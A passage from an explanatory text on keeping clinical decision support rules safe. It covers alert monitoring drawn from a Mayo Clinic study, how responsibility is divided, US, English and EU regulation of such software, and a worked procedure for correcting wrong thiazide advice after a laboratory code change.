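An unusual alert count shows that something has changed, but the cause may be outside the software. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 interruptive alerts at Mayo Clinic from January to June 2023, using reporting tools already in its Epic record. They excluded warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

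Eleven alerts produced nearly half of the overrides. Clinicians overrode these alerts about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. Eight had been firing at a steady rate, and the firing rate of the other three had risen sharply. The researchers showed the results to an existing panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff, who could review the worst alerts in one meeting.

The panel could suggest causes for the steady alerts. The most frequent of these alerts, which fired 303,166 times, asked doctors to verify the medicines a patient took before admission. It appeared if a doctor opened the task before the pharmacist had finished their part. Several others existed to meet regulatory requirements.

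One of the alerts that had begun firing more often was unfamiliar to the panel. It warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. The number of times it fired jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site, and it came to account for almost 10% of overridden alerts. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to it during the study period.

The explanation came from interviews with clinical staff. Around the time of the spike, Mayo Clinic had replaced universal masking for Covid-19 with a requirement to wear masks only around high-risk patients. The alert had originally given infection control staff a list of patients to check, but a later change made it interrupt nurses and doctors as well. The nurses at the affected site considered this work outside their role, and many were new to the job. The researchers recommended showing the alert only to infection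 control staff, without interrupting them. They did not report how many alerts fired after the redesign.

The software was following its rules, but nurses were getting thousands of alerts that they did not think were their responsibility. A team that checked only the software might have dismissed the spike as a false alarm. Anyone investigating a spike should therefore check the program and also ask clinical managers what changed that week.

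Mayo Clinic's approach suits alerts that fire too often. A rule that has stopped firing produces no overrides, so it can't appear on a list of the most overridden alerts. The researchers also marked a trend as changed only if the rate at least doubled or halved, so a slow decline would not qualify.

### A monitoring schedule

The schedule below combines these methods with the load alarms described earlier. The intervals and limits are suggestions that a hospital can adjust after seeing how many false alarms they produce.

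| When | Check | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| After every data load | Record counts for each data type and site | A load fails or a count is outside its usual range |
| Every morning, before clinics open | Live test patients and the engine's error log | An output is wrong or missing |
| Every day | The previous day's firings for each rule, and all new comments | A count is more than three standard deviations from the expected number, or a comment disputes a fact |
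| Every week | Weekly means and cumulative sums, against a fixed reference period | Either passes its limit |
| Every month | 20 charts, half from patients who got no advice | The engine's facts differ from the chart |
| Every three months | A graph of each rule's firings over several years, and the most overridden alerts | Nobody can explain a change |
| At the start of a season | Seasonal rules, such as flu vaccination | A rule is still switched off |
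| After any change to the rules, record or connected systems | All regression tests and live test patients, then daily counts for two weeks | Any result changes unexpectedly |
| During a new rule's first three months | A clinician's review of a sample of its advice | Any advice is wrong |

A small clinic may lack the staff or alert volume for statistical monitoring, but it could start with the live test patients and the comments. Both take minutes a day to check, and the test patients cover silent failures that don't show up in the comments.

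## Assigning responsibility and correcting wrong advice

Suppose a laboratory software upgrade gives potassium a new code. The engine keeps using the last result under the old code, and a doctor accepts its suggestion of a thiazide for a patient whose potassium is now 2.9 mmol/L. The rule's author, the software supplier, the hospital and the doctor may each be able to show that they followed their own instructions.

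### Dividing the duties

A practical approach is to assign responsibility for each kind of fault to whoever can detect and correct it. Legal liability is separate and depends on the country and the contracts.

| Party | Controls | Main duties | In the potassium example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule's author | Medical logic and messages | Define each fact, its unit and its age limit, and what happens if it is missing | Require a check for newer results |
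| Record or laboratory supplier | Storage, interfaces and upgrades | Deliver data as documented, announce changes, help repair wrong data | Announce the new code before the upgrade |
| Hospital | Mapping, local settings and choice of rules | Test the mapping, monitor the advice, suspend faulty rules | Add the new code and test it |
| Clinician | The decision about this patient | Compare the advice with the patient and the displayed facts, report errors | Question an old result if the screen shows its date |

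A hospital that writes its own rules also takes on the author's duties.

What the hospital can fairly expect of the clinician depends on what the screen showed. A doctor who ignores a displayed potassium of 2.9 has made a different mistake from one whose screen showed "4.1, no newer result".

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a fault lies between two systems that each meet their own specification. The sender's staff check that a message leaves and the receiver's staff check that it loads, but both may fail to check that the data still has the meaning the rule was written for. VA and Oracle Health missed the wrong drug identifiers this way.

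The hospital can make one person responsible for each critical fact, from the screen where staff enter it to the advice that uses it. The person responsible for potassium would enter a test result of 2.9 in the laboratory system and confirm that the engine withholds the thiazide suggestion. They also need the authority to suspend the rule. Contracts should require both suppliers to provide logs and help with repairs even while they dispute who pays.

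### When US law treats advice software as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes decision support that meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or sensors, or patterns in such signals.
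2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The thiazide rule uses a clinic blood pressure and a potassium result, and the FDA counts both as medical information. One of the agency's examples of non-device software uses a patient's diagnosis and other facts to show the current treatment guideline for hypertension. But a program that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings from the record to detect deterioration is a device, because the FDA treats repeated readings as a pattern.

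Whether a program qualifies for the exclusion also depends on urgency. One that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can qualify, but one that detects sepsis and raises an alarm cannot. The rule described earlier, which pages an emergency doctor about low potassium in a patient on digoxin, could therefore be a device, even though it uses much the same facts as the prescribing check.

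The fourth criterion matters because the exclusion relies on the clinician to catch errors. The FDA cites automation bias and considers a clinician making an urgent decision unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. For less urgent advice, it recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended patients, the required data and their quality, the logic, and how the developer validated it. It also recommends that the output identify missing, corrupted or unexpected values for the patient. In one example about kidney failure treatment, the software shows the clinician whether any expected data were missing from the record.

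A rule-based engine can meet these recommendations fairly easily because reviewers can trace its advice. However, the criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do. The FDA suggests usability testing in some cases but does not require evidence that clinicians review the advice in routine use. Clinicians also can't review advice that fails to appear.

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version, and issued a minor correction on 29 January. The agency still considers that software giving one recommendation instead of a list fails the third criterion, but it now does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Several drug classes may suit a patient with hypertension, so software that lists them is more likely to avoid those requirements than software that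 names only a thiazide.

The guidance is not binding. If excluded software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, the government can bring it back under device law after a comment period.

None of this provides a check on a hospital's mapping. The FDA asks developers to state what data their software needs, but the hospital has to supply that data. The Cures Act also excludes programs that only transfer, store or convert laboratory results, so device law would not normally cover the feed that delivers the potassium result either.

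### US certification and the disclosure rules

A second set of federal rules applies to electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme that is voluntary for suppliers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

The HTI-1 regulation requires certified software to show users where its decision support comes from. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* counts 31 items of information for predictive tools and 13 for evidence-based ones. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), predictive tools derive relationships from training or example data, so hand-written rules belong in the evidence-based group. The 13 items include a rule's published source, developer, funder and revision dates. They help a hospital spot an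 outdated rule but do not cover the age of a patient's data or the accuracy of a local mapping.

In December 2025, ONC proposed HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and ended the disclosures, often called model cards, for predictive tools. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

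The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, is narrower. It removes 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). It still ends the 31 predictive disclosures and developers' duty to apply risk management to predictive tools. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives 28 December 2026 as the main effective date, so the old requirements still apply in early December. A hospital with hand-written rules should check which of the 13 evidence-based items remain in the revised criterion.

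Certification tests what a product can do. For example, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) requires software to be able to trigger advice from medicines, allergies and diagnoses that arrive in a referral summary. A hospital using a certified product can still have a table of its own that maps incoming thiazides to the wrong drug class.

### England's paired safety standards

In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use them. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Hospitals and other care organisations must have their own processes for assessing and managing risks when they install and use a system.

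The supplier's documents are meant to support the hospital's assessment. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, lists these documents as a risk management plan, a safety case report (the argument and evidence that the product is safe) and a hazard log. The supplier might list "laboratory result missing" as a hazard, and the hospital would then record how it tests the potassium mapping and who responds if results stop arriving.

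DCB0160 applies to local mappings more directly than the US rules do because it covers the system as installed. It is still weak on faults between organisations. All 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 identified important gaps in the standards, including complex interactions between systems and collaboration across organisations. Participants also wanted stronger monitoring after installation and considered current compliance checks insufficient.

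According to the national review, bodies providing health and care must "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018. This generally means they must consider the standards and have a good reason for departing from them. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* is less precise, telling developers that compliance is legally required.

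Newer laws allow stricter versions of the standards. In July 2025, a legal change replaced "have regard to" with a duty to comply, and another in February 2026 allowed that duty to extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions of the standards. Its consultation on the revisions closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

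An engine in England may also be a medical device under UK law, which the MHRA enforces.

### European Union device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no general exclusion for advice that a clinician can review. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or treating individual patients. In a 2017 case brought by the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous law that a prescribing software function is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The thiazide engine would probably be a device in the EU even if it met all four US criteria.

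Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. A hospital that builds an engine for its own use can avoid much of this process under Article 5(5), but only if the engine still meets the general safety requirements and the hospital shows that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

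EU device law partly covers data feeds. Manufacturers must reduce the risks from interactions between their software and the IT environment around it, so they must consider that a laboratory code may change. But approving the product does not involve inspecting every hospital's mapping, and a program that only stores or transmits data usually does not count as a device.

Whether the EU's AI Act also covers hand-written rules depends on how the engine works. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", but includes some approaches that draw inferences from knowledge people have encoded.

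The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. An engine like ATHENA, which uses an encoded body of medical knowledge to choose among treatments, is therefore more likely to be covered by the Act than a single thiazide alert that checks four conditions, which is probably outside it. The guidelines are not binding, so the courts could interpret the definition differently.

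Under the EU AI Act, an AI system that is also a medical device requiring independent assessment counts as high-risk. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to ensure that the input data they control are relevant to its purpose. This could make a hospital answerable for its own data mapping. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay.

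The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a connected digital service under its control, such as a data feed that the product needs. A hospital's own laboratory feed would not normally be under the manufacturer's control.

| Rules | Who has the main duties | Coverage of data feeds and local mappings |
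|---|---|---|
| US device law | Manufacturer, if the software is a device | Indirect, through the data requirements the developer states |
| US certification | Supplier of certified record software | Tests product functions, not a hospital's mappings |
| English standards | Manufacturer and care organisation | Covers the installed system, with gaps between organisations |
| EU device law | Manufacturer | Covers foreseeable interactions, not each hospital's mapping |
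| EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | Provider and user of a high-risk AI system | Covers input data that the user controls |

### Do tighter rules make advice safer?

Supporters of lighter regulation argue that paperwork takes developers' time without helping patients. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that cutting requirements will give suppliers more time for their customers' needs and bring more competitors into the market. The US health department estimates savings of $1.55 billion. ONC also found that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. The EHR Association (2026), which represents suppliers of electronic health records, welcomed several of the changes.

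The FDA has faced a similar complaint about its 2022 guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the guidance imposed conditions that were not in the law and inhibited useful tools. A rule that favours lists over single recommendations can also make advice worse, because when only one drug is suitable, the clinician has to read about others that were added to satisfy a regulator.

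Supporters of stronger rules reply that hospitals can't manage risks that suppliers don't disclose. Most public comments on HTI-5 opposed removing the model cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that the main readers are the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, so the number of clinicians who open a card is a poor measure of its value. A large hospital can demand the same information in its contract, but a small clinic has less bargaining power. All of NHS England's focus groups, which included manufacturers, wanted to keep mandatory requirements and have them vary with the level of risk.

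Official scrutiny can reveal faults that suppliers have not made public. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to pay for treatments. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinical review. These were payment decisions, not treatment advice. The public learned of the problems only through a lawsuit over the records.

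Neither supporters nor opponents of regulation have shown how it affects patients. The $1.55 billion estimate covers compliance costs but not any harm the disclosures might have prevented. Supporters also can't assume that a standard works just because it exists. England introduced its safety standards in 2009, but the QRISK2 mapping errors may have lasted from that year until 2016.

Many of the documented malfunctions began with a changed code, a connection problem or a local edit, although much of the argument concerns the product itself. Stricter product approval would probably not have prevented them. Requirements to announce code changes, display missing data and share fault reports would address these failures more directly and cost less than a full device review of every rule.

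### Correcting wrong advice

Whichever rules apply, a hospital needs to have a correction procedure ready before a fault is found. In the potassium example, the code change is officially dated 3 March, and staff discover the fault on 20 May.

1. **Suspend the rule.** The clinical owner stops the thiazide suggestion the same day and tells clinicians that it is off. If a rule prevents serious harm, the hospital must arrange a manual check before suspending it. Technical staff save the logs, the rule and the mapping before they change anything.
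2. **Fix the start and end of the fault.** Analysts search the results for the first use of the new code instead of relying on the official date. They might find that one clinic started using it on 24 February. If programmers correct the mapping at 15:00 on 21 May but the engine's data do not reload until 03:00 on 22 May, the fault ends at the later time.
3. **List the affected patients.** Analysts run the corrected rule on each patient's data as they stood at the time of the visit, then compare the results with the advice the engine gave. The comparison includes patients who got no advice. Analysts also check the dependency list for other rules that use the potassium mapping.
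4. **Rank the patients by possible harm.** Patients who need urgent treatment come first, even if a less serious error affected many more people.
5. **Repair the stored data.** The team reloads the correct results wherever wrong ones were stored, as after any faulty system change, and keeps the wrong values in a separate archive for the investigation.
6. **Notify clinicians and patients.** Each clinician gets a list of their own affected patients, an explanation of the error and a specific action. Someone confirms that the clinician has received it. Patients who may have been harmed, or whose treatment may need to change, get a plain explanation and a contact. The hospital also has to trace patients who have moved to another clinic.
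7. **Report the incident.** The hospital informs the suppliers and its own patient safety team, then reports to the regulator where the law requires it.

In this invented example, the engine gave 1,200 thiazide suggestions during the fault, and the comparison shows that 60 were wrong because a newer potassium result was low. The comparison also shows that 90 patients should have had a suggestion but did not get one, because the engine was still using an old low result. A clinician would have to set the actual priorities, but the ranking might look like this.

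| Priority | Patients | Number | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low potassium, started a thiazide, also take digoxin | 4 | Phone the same day and arrange an urgent review |
| 2 | Low potassium, started a thiazide, no digoxin | 21 | Contact promptly and repeat the potassium test |
| 3 | Low potassium, did not start a thiazide | 35 | Check that someone has dealt with the low potassium |
| 4 | Missed a suggestion | 90 | Review blood pressure treatment at the next visit |

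The duty to report depends on whether the engine is legally a medical device. In the United States, a hospital must notify both the FDA and the manufacturer if a medical device may have caused a death, and normally the manufacturer if it may have caused a serious injury. These duties don't cover advice software that falls outside the device definition, so the hospital may have to rely on voluntary reporting. In England, staff can record the event in the NHS's national patient safety system and report device problems to the MHRA. In the EU, a device manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner after a death or a serious threat to public health.

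An early report should describe the fault even if nobody knows the cause yet. Another hospital with the same laboratory software may have the same mapping error and can start checking its potassium results while the investigation continues.
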